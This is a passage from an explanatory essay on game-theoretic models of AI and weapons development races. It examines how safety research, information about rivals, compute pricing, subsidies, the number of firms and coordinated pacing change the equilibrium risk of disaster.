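The model's practical lessons are mainly for people who make dangerous technologies safer. Stafford and colleagues discuss fully autonomous weapons. They wrote in 2022 that major military powers had held back from deploying these weapons because they feared killing civilians or accidentally escalating a crisis. If the weapons became somewhat more reliable, governments might decide they were safe enough to deploy even though substantial risks remained.

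They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share results until the work can make powerful weapons much safer. Suppose enmity is 0.6 and the full deployment risk is 40 percent, so the overall risk is 8 percent. Publishing a method that lowers the full deployment risk to 25 percent would raise the overall risk to 27 percent. If the researchers waited until they could lower the full deployment risk to 7 percent, the overall risk would fall to 7.5 percent.

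Withholding a safety method raises risk if states are already deploying their strongest versions. With the same enmity and a full deployment risk of 25 percent, withholding a method that would lower it to 19 percent leaves the overall risk at 27 percent instead of 20. Researchers would need to know whether fear of disaster is holding the states back, and a state has reasons to hide this. Stafford and colleagues do not recommend secrecy in general, and they think sharing reduces risk where hostile states would deploy anyway.

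Their other suggestion is to make a weaker version of the technology safer first, so that states choose it over a stronger and riskier one. In the example with an enmity of 0.3 and a full deployment risk of 19 percent, lowering the weaker version's risk from 5 to 2 percent reduces the overall risk from 10 to 3 percent. The states then choose the weaker version even when they are level. Lowering the full deployment risk from 19 to 16 percent instead would raise the overall risk to 17 percent.

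Making the weaker version safer can also backfire. If full deployment carries a 25 percent risk, the leader waits and the overall risk is 4 percent. Lowering the weaker version's risk from 5 to 4 percent makes it just attractive enough for the leader to deploy, and the overall risk rises to about 6 percent. Lowering the weaker version's risk to 2 percent would have reduced the overall risk to 3 percent. Making the weaker version safer works better when the leader would otherwise deploy something more dangerous than when it would otherwise wait.

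Rival states would have reasons to be careful about sharing safety research even if neither responded to it by deploying a riskier system. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) considers whether joint safety research could advance a rival's capabilities, reveal sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. For example, tests of whether an AI model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon may involve national security secrets.

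Sharing can also be part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries in return for the laggard agreeing not to pursue one kind of technology. The pact is self-enforcing, meaning both sides prefer to keep it even without an outside authority to punish violations. If the leader shared safety research on those terms, the laggard would have to accept a limit on what it could deploy, whereas a published method leaves both states free to use it as they like.

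## What rivals know about each other

In the model by Stafford and colleagues, each of the two states always knows how far the other has got. Real competitors often have to guess, and a wrong guess can change how much risk they take. The windfall clause study used the race model by Armstrong and colleagues and assumed that the teams' abilities were known, but the model can also be solved for teams that know less.

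### Three information conditions

In Armstrong and colleagues' race, each of *n* teams has an ability, *x*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and *μ*. As before, performance is *x* − *s*, where *s* is the level of safety the team chooses, from 0 to 1. A team can gain at most one unit of performance by dropping all its precautions, so when *μ* is large, ability usually matters more than skimping on safety.

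In the first condition, no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. This sounds odd, but Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to it, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same safety. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is enmity. The cut also costs the team *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases that it would have won anyway. The two balance when

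*s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

In the second condition, each team knows only its own ability and chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1, so abler teams are safer. In the third, everyone knows everyone's ability, and the leader's safety is again its lead divided by enmity. The formulas give these risks for two teams:

| Enmity | *μ* | No information | Own ability only | Everyone's ability |
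|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

A race is always safest when teams know neither their own ability nor their rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". A team that doesn't know its ability can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would win it the race or only add danger to a race it was already winning.

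Which of the other two conditions is safer depends on *μ* and enmity. When teams know only their own ability, the weak ones cut corners, and a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too. When teams know everyone's ability, a strong leader also cuts corners if another team is close behind. A close second is more common than a field of weak teams when *μ* is large, which makes public information more dangerous. Public information is safer when enmity is low and *μ* is small.

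Adding teams raises the risk in the first and third conditions, unless the first is already perfectly safe. In the second, it can lower the risk. With an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19 to 44 percent if *μ* is 2, but lowers it from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent if *μ* is 6, because five teams are very unlikely to all be weak.

### When luck also decides the race

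In this model, a team that is even slightly ahead is certain to win. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a post written partly with Nuño Sempere, argues that this assumption drives much of the race to the bottom, because a tiny cut in safety can turn a certain loss into a certain win and so is nearly always worth making. The post replaces the sudden jump with a chance of winning that rises gradually. One reader concluded that letting teams know more about each other probably does little harm in real races, where nobody is sure who will win and the runner-up can still earn a lot.

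Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model by Armstrong and colleagues. They keep the same abilities and safety levels, but use the logistic contest to decide the winner. For the first of two states,

expected payoff = *p* × *s*₁ + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *e*) × *s*₂

where *p*, its chance of winning, comes from the logistic formula with *x* − *s* as performance and *m* as decisiveness. The payoff adds the value of a safe win to the value of a safe loss.

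Suppose neither state knows any abilities. Let *D* be the amount by which a small gain in performance raises the chance of winning, per unit, averaged over all the abilities the two states might have. Cutting safety by *ε* then brings an extra *εD* chance of winning, worth *es* each time, and costs *ε* in the half of cases that the state would have won anyway. In equilibrium,

*s* = 1/(2*eD*), up to a maximum of 1

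As decisiveness grows without limit, *D* approaches 1/*μ* and the formula becomes the earlier one for two teams. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the risk is zero when *m* = 2, 31 percent when *m* = 5, 42 percent when *m* = 10, and 50 percent in the limit. The risk is lower when decisiveness is low because luck then mostly decides the race, and a state that cuts corners takes on danger for little gain.

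This might explain why leading AI laboratories kept investing in safety even though they regularly published their capability results and so knew roughly how close they were to each other. This puzzled Emery-Xu and his co-authors when they summarised their work in *Information in risky technology races*, and they suggest that the path to advanced AI was uncertain enough to make cutting corners a poor bet.

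### Is it safer to know a rival's ability?

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when information is public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut their safety sharply. In their main example, with *μ* = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is above about 6. They conclude that openness helps in the early, uncertain stages of a technology but is dangerous in the final stages.

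The private-information formula is flawed because it treats a rival as if it knew the sum of its ability and its luck when it chose its safety level. If all states have the same ability and know it, nothing is hidden, so private and public information should give the same risk. With *e* = 1 and *m* = 4, however, the risk is 50 percent under public information and 65 percent under the private-information formula. Solving the game directly from its payoffs, with the values in the main example and *m* = 5, gives a risk of about 30 percent with private information and 39 percent with public information, so public information is riskier even below the reported crossing point. The case for openness looks stronger when enmity is low, as in the table above, than when the race is merely uncertain.

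The article's historical cases illustrate the two effects but can't show which is larger. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built up its own force. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The hidden gap encouraged a race that credible disclosure might have prevented. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed the United States that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite programme that he had allowed to proceed slowly. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals did not respond with their own programmes.

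### When the loser can also cause a disaster

In the races described so far, only the winner's system is dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser runs risky tests along the way. They define overall safety as a weighted average, with weight *γ* on the winner's safety and 1 − *γ* on the loser's. They call this safety sharing, by which they mean sharing responsibility for the risk, not sharing safety technology.

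With no information, equilibrium safety is the earlier level multiplied by *γ* + (1 − *γ*)(1 − *e*), as long as the result is below 1. In the main example with *m* = 10, the risk is 11 percent if only the winner's safety matters and 51 percent if both states' safety matters equally. The risk is higher in the second case because each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, just as a country gets only part of the benefit of cutting its carbon emissions. The simulations for private and public information also show higher risk when both states' safety matters.

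Higher enmity never makes the race safer under any of the three conditions. With no information and the same values, there is no risk until enmity reaches about 0.8, after which the risk rises to 11 percent at 0.9 and 20 percent at 1. Enmity can be high because two states are old rivals, or because the technology would give the winner a large advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect little corner-cutting in a race to build the next fighter jet, even between bitter rivals, because losing would not change much.

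States also differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. A state that minds a disaster less takes less care, and a more careful rival responds by choosing less safety than it would against a state like itself.

*Information in risky technology races* suggests giving highly capable competitors more reason to be careful when losers can cause disasters, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. Whether sharing helps depends on how the knowledge changes the leader's options.

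### Making safety cheaper

In both models, each unit of safety always reduces performance by one unit. The following calculation, which is not in either paper, changes that reduction to *c* units, so that performance is *x* − *cs*. It shows what happens when a safety breakthrough lowers *c*, as it might if a laboratory found a way to run the same safety tests in one week instead of four.

With no information, cutting safety by *ε* now raises the chance of winning by *εcD*. The rest of the balance is the same as before:

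*e* × *s* × *c* × *D* = 1/2, so *s* = 1/(2*ecD*), up to a maximum of 1

The two developers still choose the same safety as each other, so only ability and luck separate them and *D* does not change. A lower *c* therefore raises equilibrium safety. With *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 and *m* = 10, safety is 0.58 when *c* = 1, 0.73 when *c* = 0.8, and 0.97 when *c* = 0.6.

Each developer gives up the same amount of performance for safety, *cs* = 0.58, in all three cases. Neither speeds up until both are completely safe, so there is no risk compensation before then. After that, they use further savings to go faster, but the risk is already zero.

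The developers don't speed up, because the fastest option is as dangerous as before. A developer that gives up no performance has no safety, whatever the value of *c*. When *c* falls to 0.8, the survival probability of a developer that gives up 0.1 units rises from 0.10 to 0.125, and that of one that gives up 0.5 units rises from 0.50 to 0.625. The absolute gain is larger at lower speeds, but the proportional gain is 25 percent at every speed except the fastest, so the balance between safety and speed stays the same. For Trammell's shopper, survival has become cheaper but capability has not.

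Now suppose that a different breakthrough prevents a fraction *q* of disasters at every speed, including the fastest. It might be a monitoring system that catches one dangerous action in five however careless the developer has been. If *c* is 1 again, survival is *q* + (1 − *q*)*s*. With maximum enmity, equilibrium survival is

*P* = (1 − *q*)/(2*D*)

as long as this is above *q*. Beyond that point developers take no precautions, and *P* = *q*.

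| Breakthrough | Performance given up | Risk if developers kept their old speed | Risk after they adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 42% | 42% |
| Safety costs 0.8 | 0.58 | 27% | 27% |
| Safety costs 0.6 | 0.58 | 3% | 3% |
| Prevents a fifth of disasters | 0.33 | 34% | 54% |
| Prevents half of disasters | 0 | 21% | 50% |
| Prevents four fifths of disasters | 0 | 8% | 20% |

A monitor that prevents a fifth of disasters makes a disaster more likely, because the developers cut their precautions from 0.58 to 0.33, which loses more safety than the monitor adds. They cut them because each unit of precaution now prevents fewer disasters, since the monitor would have stopped some of them anyway, but still reduces performance by a full unit. Once they have no precautions left to cut, a better monitor lowers the risk, but it must prevent more than 58 percent of disasters before the race is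 as safe as it was without one. The monitor meets one of the two conditions that Modeling Cooperation gives for total risk to rise, since it improves safety at all levels of performance.

Both calculations assume that added safety reduces performance at a constant rate and that developers know how well their precautions work. In a manuscript of the same article, Emery-Xu and colleagues call these assumptions restrictive. They expect a risk-averse state to invest less in safety research if it is unsure what the research will achieve.

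### Beliefs about a rival's safety technology

The three information conditions concern a rival's ability. A developer may know exactly how capable its rival's systems are and still not know which safety methods the rival has, or what the rival will do with them.

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* gives a rule for when a developer should move resources from safety to speed. It should do so only if

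(proportional fall in its chance of being safe) / (proportional rise in its chance of winning) < proportional loss of value if the rival wins

The right side depends on how safe the rival is. Suppose a developer values a rival's safe success at 70 percent of its own. If both are equally safe, the rival's victory is worth 30 percent less to the developer than its own. If the rival is 1.5 times as likely as the developer to be safe, the rival's victory is worth 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times as much as the developer's own, so the developer should slow down. Taken alone, learning that a rival has a good safety method is therefore a reason to race less. The exception is maximum enmity, where the developer places no value on a rival's safe win.

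But the rival may also use the method to go faster. The payoff used by Emery-Xu and colleagues can be extended to compare the two effects. For two developers of equal and known ability, where the first has a method that prevents a fraction *q* of disasters at every speed, the first developer's best choice satisfies

own survival = (1 − *e*) × rival's survival + (1 − *q*) / (*m* × rival's chance of winning)

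unless it is already at full safety or has no precautions left. A safer rival raises the first term. A faster rival is more likely to win, which lowers the second term. The developer then takes more risk, partly because its own carelessness matters only if it wins, and it now expects to win less often.

Let *m* = 5, *e* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.25. Before the method exists, both developers choose precautions of 0.80, and the risk is 20 percent. If a developer gets the method and changes nothing else, the risk from its system falls to 15 percent. Its best choice depends on what it believes:

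| Belief about the rival | Developer's precautions | Risk from its system |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks the method and won't change its behaviour | 0.71 | 22% |
| Has the method but will keep its old precautions | 0.72 | 21% |
| Has the method and will use it to speed up equally | 0.47 | 40% |

Even in the first two rows, the developer takes enough extra risk to cancel the whole safety gain, so it doesn't need to expect anything of its rival to take more risk. Believing that the rival has the method makes the developer very slightly more careful. Most of the increase in danger comes from believing that the rival will speed up.

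This belief can do harm even if no method exists. Suppose a developer wrongly thinks that its rival has the method and will use it to race. The developer cuts its precautions from 0.80 to 0.60, and the risk from its system doubles to 40 percent. If the rival has changed nothing, the overall risk rises from 20 to 34 percent. Albert Einstein, who had encouraged the American atomic bomb project, later said that he would have done nothing for it if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

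If a developer announces a safety method without saying how it will use it, its rivals may assume it will deploy more aggressively. A credible promise to keep its deployment plans unchanged would be more useful to them than the technical details, but they would need a way to check it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that firms have more difficulty cooperating on restraint when new capabilities stay hidden until deployment. Their *Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines slow detection and distrust between firms that could stop.

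It is less clear what real developers believe. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, a forum post, conjectures that financial incentives may lead reckless laboratories to reject even convincing safety research. If so, a cautious laboratory can't assume that a published method will make its rivals safer, so it has more reason to want to beat them. This conjecture is based on an argument about incentives, and the models here don't test it because they assume that a developer uses any method it has.

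Developers may also disagree about whose system would be safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap", in which players hold different beliefs about the danger of each other's AI. A preliminary extension derives the difference from unequal investment in safety research. If two equally safe developers each think the other is only half as safe, each expects to lose 65 percent of the value when the other wins, instead of 30 percent. Under the rule for moving resources, each will then accept more risk to stop the other from winning. Better safety research could make the problem worse if each developer trusts only its own.

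## Dividing compute between safety and speed

Even a good safety method takes computing power, or compute, to apply. Chips that are testing one system for hidden flaws can't train a stronger one at the same time. Two models describe how competing developers divide their resources between safety and speed. They also help distinguish giving developers more resources from giving them better safety tools, which are easy to confuse.

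### How compute becomes safety and performance

In the model by Jensen and colleagues, each developer buys compute at a price *r* per unit. It uses an amount *X*ₚ to improve performance and an amount *X*ₛ to improve safety:

performance: *p* = *B* × *X*ₚᵝ

safety: *s* = *A* × *X*ₛᵅ / *p*ᶿ

Safety, *s*, is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. If *s* = 3, the odds are three to one, a probability of 75 percent. *B* is the productivity of performance spending. *A* is the productivity of safety spending, so it represents safety technology.

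The exponents α and β describe how safety and performance grow with compute. If both are 0.5, a developer needs four times as much compute to double either one. The exponent θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. With θ = 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster. Jensen and colleagues also allow θ to be close to zero or negative. This might be the case for self-driving cars, since few customers would buy a car that performed well but was unsafe. The performance formula has good experimental support, but the safety formula has much less.

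A developer's chance of winning, *q*, is its share of total performance, which is the ratio contest with a decisiveness of 1. The prize is worth 1. In the main version, every developer can cause a disaster, so the survival probability, *P*, is the product of all the developers' individual chances of avoiding one. Each developer pays *d* if there is a disaster:

expected payoff = *P* × *q* − (1 − *P*) × *d* − *r* × (*X*ₛ + *X*ₚ)

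Jensen and colleagues use a computer to look for equilibria. The program starts with a guess, then repeatedly calculates each developer's best reply to the others' last choices until the choices stop changing. The researchers test each claim at many combinations of parameters and describe the results as robust observations about the model rather than mathematical proofs.

### When more expensive compute lowers the risk

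Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the price of compute falls to a quarter. If developers spend the same amount of money, they have four times as much compute for both safety and performance. The extra performance compute doubles their performance. The extra safety compute doubles the odds of avoiding a disaster, but the higher performance divides those odds by 2ᶿ. The two effects cancel if θ = 1, and the odds fall to half their original value if θ = 2.

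Jensen and colleagues find that, among identical developers, more expensive compute lowers the risk if and only if θ > α/β, or equivalently θβ > α. Under this condition, an equal percentage increase in both kinds of spending makes developers less safe. When θ = 1, the condition is that performance grows faster with compute than safety does. The paper's introduction reverses this comparison, but its equations and numerical results match the version given here.

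The first-order conditions of the model confirm the finding for two identical developers. The price and the two productivities affect the risk only through a single number:

*A* × *r*^(θβ − α) / *B*ᶿ

If α is at most 0.5 and θ is not negative, the risk falls whenever this number rises. A higher price raises this number when θβ is greater than α and lowers it when θβ is less than α. Higher productivity in performance never makes the developers safer.

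It is hard to say which side of the line AI is on. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models' helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as the models got larger. But those experiments measured model size, not the compute spent, and refusing to answer harmful questions is only a small part of avoiding a disaster.

### When safety spending becomes more productive

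Better safety tools raise *A* without changing the price of compute. Jensen and colleagues do not study this change separately, but its effect can be derived from their equations.

If two identical developers have α = β = 0.5, θ = 1, *A* = 3, *B* = 1 and *d* = 0, each spends 3.5 percent of the prize's value on safety and the same on performance in equilibrium. Each has a 75 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, and the overall risk of disaster is 43.8 percent.

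Now a breakthrough doubles *A*. If neither developer changed its spending, the odds would improve to six to one and the overall risk would fall to 26.5 percent. Instead, each developer increases its performance spending by about half, to 5.3 percent of the prize, and cuts its safety spending to 3.0 percent. As a result, the odds improve only to about 4.5 to one and the overall risk falls only to 32.9 percent, so the developers lose 37 percent of the safety gain.

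This loss combines crowding out and risk compensation. The cut in safety spending accounts for about 1.6 of the 6.4 percentage points lost, and the increase in performance accounts for the rest. With two developers, crowding out occurs only if each developer's own chance of avoiding a disaster is above two thirds. Below that, each spends more on safety after a breakthrough.

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of θ, adjusting *A* so that the risk always starts at 43.8 percent. It also shows the effect of making compute ten times cheaper.

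| θ | Risk with compute ten times cheaper | Risk with safety spending twice as productive | Share of the safety gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32.5% | 30.5% | 23% |
| 1 | 43.8% | 32.9% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 48.2% | 37.0% | 61% |

Cheaper compute can raise or lower risk, depending on θ. Better safety tools lower risk in every row, although developers offset more of the gain when safety is harder to maintain at high performance. A government therefore could not conclude that better safety tools would make developers less safe just because cheaper compute did.

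Compensation is partial because performance costs money. If developers had to pay for safety compute but could increase performance for free, then with θ = 1 each would raise performance until its chance of avoiding a disaster was 50 percent, however large *A* was. The overall risk would stay at 75 percent, and compensation would be full, as in the race between companies based on Modeling Cooperation's thought experiment.

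False beliefs about *A* can make the risk rise instead of fall. If both developers wrongly think that safety spending has become twice as productive, they adjust their spending as if it had, and the risk rises from 44 to 52 percent. With that belief, the risk rises unless the true improvement is at least a third. It is therefore important to test new safety methods carefully before announcing how well they work.

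In the example with θ = 1, giving the better tools to only one developer still lowers the overall risk, to 39 percent, but by less than giving them to both. The other developer becomes slightly less safe than before because its rival can now compete harder.

### Subsidising one developer

A government or a cloud provider might offer cheap compute to one developer and not to its rivals. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy can bring the risk of disaster arbitrarily close to zero, as long as developers would lose more than just the prize in a disaster. The favoured developer gets so far ahead that it no longer has to neglect safety to win, and its rivals can barely compete.

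A smaller subsidy may increase the risk. Unless θ is low, the risk rises at first as one developer's price falls, and drops only when that developer's advantage becomes very large. The result for large subsidies also assumes that performance is useful only for winning. If the favoured developer wanted a more capable system for its own sake, it might keep improving performance after its rivals had fallen far behind.

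When one developer turns compute into performance better than the other, whom to subsidise depends on θ. If θ is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety, but subsidising the stronger one widens its lead and gives the weaker one a reason to cut corners. It is therefore better to subsidise the weaker one. If θ is high, narrowing the gap makes both cut corners, so it is better to subsidise the stronger one. At the highest values of θ that Jensen and colleagues plot, the safest policy is to subsidise neither. These results assume that either developer can cause a disaster. If only the winner can, subsidising the stronger one is better whenever θ is above −1.

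Supporting the more careful developer does not reliably reduce risk. In a model by Jensen and colleagues, one developer knows the true value of *A*, while the other thinks safety is easier to achieve than it is. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the second developer is extremely overconfident, subsidising the first is safer, but when their beliefs are closer, subsidising the second can be safer.

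A developer may also be careful because it would lose more in a disaster. *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, an earlier post on the model, shows that raising this loss for both developers makes both safer. But when only one has more to lose, subsidising that developer often has worse results than subsidising its rival. The less careful developer cuts back on safety when its competitor is subsidised. The careful developer cuts back less when the subsidy goes to the less careful one, which is then ahead and under less pressure.

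Jensen's plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety. It describes a discount for developers that pass a safety audit as more promising. This discount would reward safety directly, whereas an ordinary one leaves developers free to spend the savings on performance.

### Firms with a fixed budget

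Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between safety and speed. The more it puts into safety, the lower the chance that its AGI brings doom, but the longer the AGI takes to build and the less likely the firm is to finish first.

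An invented example with these features shows how the model's main results can arise. There are *N* firms with *R* units of resources each. A firm that spends a fraction *t* of its resources on speed has a speed of *tR*, and if it gets to AGI first, the chance of doom is *t*. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the others, while doom costs every firm 1. Each unit of speed gives a firm a 5 percent chance per year of reaching AGI, and firms discount the future at 5 percent per year. A firm's expected payoff is then

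[own speed × (1 − 2*t*) − sum over rivals of (rival's speed × rival's *t*)] / (1 + total speed)

In equilibrium all firms choose the same *t*, which satisfies

(3*N* − 1)*Rt*² + (4 − (*N* − 1)*R*)*t* = 1

For two firms with one unit each, this becomes 5*t*² + 3*t* = 1. Each firm spends about 24 percent of its resources on speed, so the risk of doom when AGI arrives is also 24 percent.

The example shows why Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that risk rises when more firms share a fixed pool of resources. With a pool of six units, the doom risk is 17 percent if one firm owns it all, 23 percent if two firms share it, 25 percent with three firms and 27 percent with six. A firm that speeds up benefits partly by winning races that a rival would otherwise have won. With more firms, each is less likely to win at its current speed, so there are more such races for it to win. In Polborn's (2025)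 contest, where players do not have to devote resources to safety, adding players usually lowers the risk.

### Racing towards something with negative value

If there are enough firms, they race even though AGI has a negative expected value for each of them. Suppose there are six firms with one unit of resources each. When AGI arrives, each firm has a 12 percent chance of having won safely, and there is a 27 percent chance that everyone dies. With delay taken into account, the race is worth −0.09 to each firm, so all of them would be better off if nobody raced.

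But a firm that dropped out alone would do worse, with an expected payoff of −0.16. The other five would continue, and the firm would still face the risk of doom but have no chance of winning. In a UChicago Harris article (2026), Dziuda likewise explains that a catastrophe affects firms whether or not they are in the market, so "they may as well participate".

This could explain why some AI executives warn about catastrophe while investing billions of dollars in AI. They may also sincerely want regulation, because a rule that slowed every firm would benefit each of them in a way that slowing down alone could not. Their behaviour has other possible explanations, such as a belief that their own company would be safer than its rivals.

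States can face a similar problem. The standard theory of investment predicts that people will wait when the outcome is very uncertain, but the United States and China have accelerated their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. Tan's *The Suicide Region* explains this with a model in which each side tries to act before the other and both sides' choices affect the risk of catastrophe.

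### The critical market size

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical number of firms at which the expected value of AGI changes from positive to negative. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk of doom when there are fewer firms than the critical number, but raises it when there are more.

In the example, the critical number is three:

| Firms | Expected value of AGI to each firm when it arrives (1 unit each) | Doom risk, 1 unit each | Doom risk, 4 units each |
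|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 22% | 18% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 24% | 22% |
| 3 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | −0.15 | 27% | 29% |
| 10 | −0.22 | 29% | 30% |

The reversal comes from the firms' impatience. Both firms expect to gain from AGI and want it soon, which is one reason they spend resources on speed. With more resources, AGI arrives soon anyway, so hurrying saves less time and the firms can spend a larger fraction of their resources on safety.

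Six firms expect to lose from AGI, so they want it to arrive later. This gives each firm some reason to hold back, but not enough to stop. If a firm's rivals have more resources, holding back delays AGI by less, so the firm has less reason to do it.

The critical number depends on how bad doom is compared with winning. If doom were only half as bad for each firm as a safe win is good, the number in the example would be four instead of three. A government would have trouble finding this number in practice because it would need to know how the firms themselves value winning and doom, and how much safety their money can buy.

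The result weakens the case for limiting computing power. Dziuda suggests that a government might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and new capability. In the example, dividing the resources of six firms between two would lower the doom risk from 27 to 23 percent, and then doubling the two firms' resources would lower it only to 22 percent. UChicago Harris also describes a public AI project prioritizing safety over speed, which could lower the risk partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful.

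### More resources or better safety tools

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result about resources does not by itself show what better safety tools would do. In the invented example, suppose new tools divide the doom risk by *A* at every split between speed and safety, so that it becomes *t*/*A*. The equilibrium risk is then the same as if each firm had received *A* times as many resources and no new tools, because a firm can use either kind of help to go *A* times as fast at the same risk.

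If *A* doubles, the risk with two firms falls only from 23.9 to 23.2 percent, although it would have halved if the firms had kept their old split of compute. With three firms the risk does not change, and with six it rises from 27.4 to 28.1 percent. In this example, the critical market size also separates the markets where better safety tools lower risk from those where they raise it.

Even with six firms, better tools eventually lower the risk. When *A* reaches 3.5, the firms put all their resources into speed, so they can no longer offset further improvements by moving resources out of safety. The risk is then 29 percent, and it falls to 14 percent if *A* doubles again.

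The equivalence between tools and resources depends on how the tools work. If the tools had reduced the risk only for firms that spent most of their resources on safety, a firm could not have used them to go faster. The equivalence also fails in Jensen and colleagues' model, where doubling *A* lowers the risk even when cheaper compute raises it.

The two models also differ in what a developer can do with resources it doesn't spend on speed. In Jensen and colleagues' model, it can keep the money, so going faster has a financial cost as well as adding danger. In the other model, the developer has a fixed budget that it can only divide between speed and safety, and a safety breakthrough reduces how much it needs to spend on safety.

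Real developers fall in between because they can also use their chips to serve customers. Gan's model includes this third use, although its labs ignore revenue from customers when choosing their speed. Each lab always devotes 5 percent of its compute to safety, so crowding out cannot occur. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept their old speed, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Instead, the labs raise the share of compute they use for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. With larger improvements, the labs also lose about a quarter to a third of the potential risk reduction.

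The labs speed up because the better methods have already removed some of the danger, so an extra month of safety research removes less. The same would happen without competition. When Gan's labs all use the single research share that is best for them jointly, the same improvement raises that share from 0.06 to 0.22 percent of compute, and the risk still falls from 5.8 to 4.9 percent.

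## When danger makes rivals slow down together

In most of the earlier models, each competitor chooses only once, so neither can make slowing down conditional on the other doing the same. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study firms that can watch each other and respond. A shared danger may then lead both firms to slow down, and a safety improvement that reduces the danger can remove their reason to do so.

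### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose how fast to develop at every moment, from a complete pause to one unit of capability per year. A safety threshold, the highest capability that carries no risk, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. If either firm is above it, both face a hazard λ, the yearly rate at which a disaster strikes and ends their profits for good. The hazard continues even if both firms pause, until the threshold catches up with the more capable firm.

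A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. Suppose α = 0.07 and β = 0.03, so that each firm's profit rises about 4 percent when both advance by one unit. Both firms discount future profits at *r* = 15 percent per year.

The two patterns of behaviour that matter most are racing and pacing. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, two firms that are level at the threshold advance exactly as fast as the threshold rises, so they face no risk. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it.

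The simplest case has the same hazard everywhere above the threshold. For two firms that start level at the threshold, the two patterns are worth, per unit of current profit,

racing: 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ)

pacing: 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

Profits grow faster under racing, but the hazard acts like an addition to the discount rate. Racing is worth more when

λ < (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The right side is the profit growth that both firms give up by pacing. With *g* = 0.5, it is 2 percent per year.

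### Low, intermediate and high hazard

This cutoff is the lower of two in the paper's main theorem. Below it, racing is an equilibrium. Level firms pacing forever along the threshold is not, because either firm could instead go at full speed and do at least as well as if both had raced.

The upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)α, or 3.5 percent in the example. It is higher because a firm that slows down alone doesn't get the gain from its rival's restraint, which is worth β per unit of capability. Between the two cutoffs, pacing and racing are both equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not, because a leader at the threshold would gain from slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

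| Speed of the threshold, *g* | Hazard above it | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Which is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 6.7 | 7.7 | Pacing |
| 0.5 | 3% | 7.1 | 7.7 | Both |
| 0.5 | 1% | 8.3 | 7.7 | Racing |
| 0.8 | 1% | 8.3 | 8.5 | Both |
| 0.8 | 3% | 7.1 | 8.5 | Pacing |

The table shows that two kinds of safety progress have opposite effects. Suppose the firms are pacing at a hazard of 3 percent, and researchers cut the hazard to 1 percent by making systems above the threshold less dangerous. Pacing is then no longer an equilibrium. If the firms start racing, the chance of a disaster within 20 years rises from zero to 18 percent. If researchers instead make the threshold rise faster, with *g* going from 0.5 to 0.8, the firms lose less growth by staying safe. The lower cutoff falls to 0.8 percent, so pacing is an equilibrium even at a hazard of 1 percent.

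At 1 percent with the slower threshold, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, so they would not want a treaty that made them pace, even though racing leaves bystanders worse off. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs a firm only its own future profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society.

### Which equilibrium the firms are in

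The theorem establishes when each pattern is an equilibrium, but it does not determine which one firms will choose when both are. The effect of a safety improvement depends on that choice. If two firms were already racing, cutting the hazard from 3 percent to 1 percent lowers their chance of disaster within 20 years from 45 percent to 18 percent, but the same cut does harm if they were pacing.

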